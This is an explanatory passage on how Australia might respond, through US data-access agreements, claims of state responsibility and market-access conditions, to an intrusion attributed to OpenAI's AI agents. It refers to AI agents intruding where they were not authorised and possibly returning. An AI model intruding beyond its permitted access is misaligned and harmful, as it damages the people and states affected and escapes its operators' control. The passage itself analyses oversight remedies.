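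Since 2024, an agreement with the United States has let Australian investigators send orders for data directly to American technology companies. Those orders cannot target American citizens or companies, so investigators probably could not use them to investigate OpenAI itself. They could instead ask the US government for help under an older treaty on criminal cases, which allows either government to refuse when its security or similar interests are at stake.

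Australia could also make demands of the United States. A state is not normally responsible for everything its companies do, so Australia would have to show that the American government had directed the agent or knowingly let the intrusion continue. That would be difficult for a first incident that surprised everyone. But once Australia had complained, American officials could no longer say they did not know about the intrusion. If the same agents returned, Australia could reasonably demand that the American government stop them.

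Australia's best leverage may be its own market, though it is much smaller than the EU's. In December 2025 its government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act, so it had no equivalent of Article 92. Parliament could still make access to logs and unreleased safety tests a condition of selling advanced agents in Australia. The government could act sooner by barring its departments from using OpenAI's models until the company had explained the intrusion.
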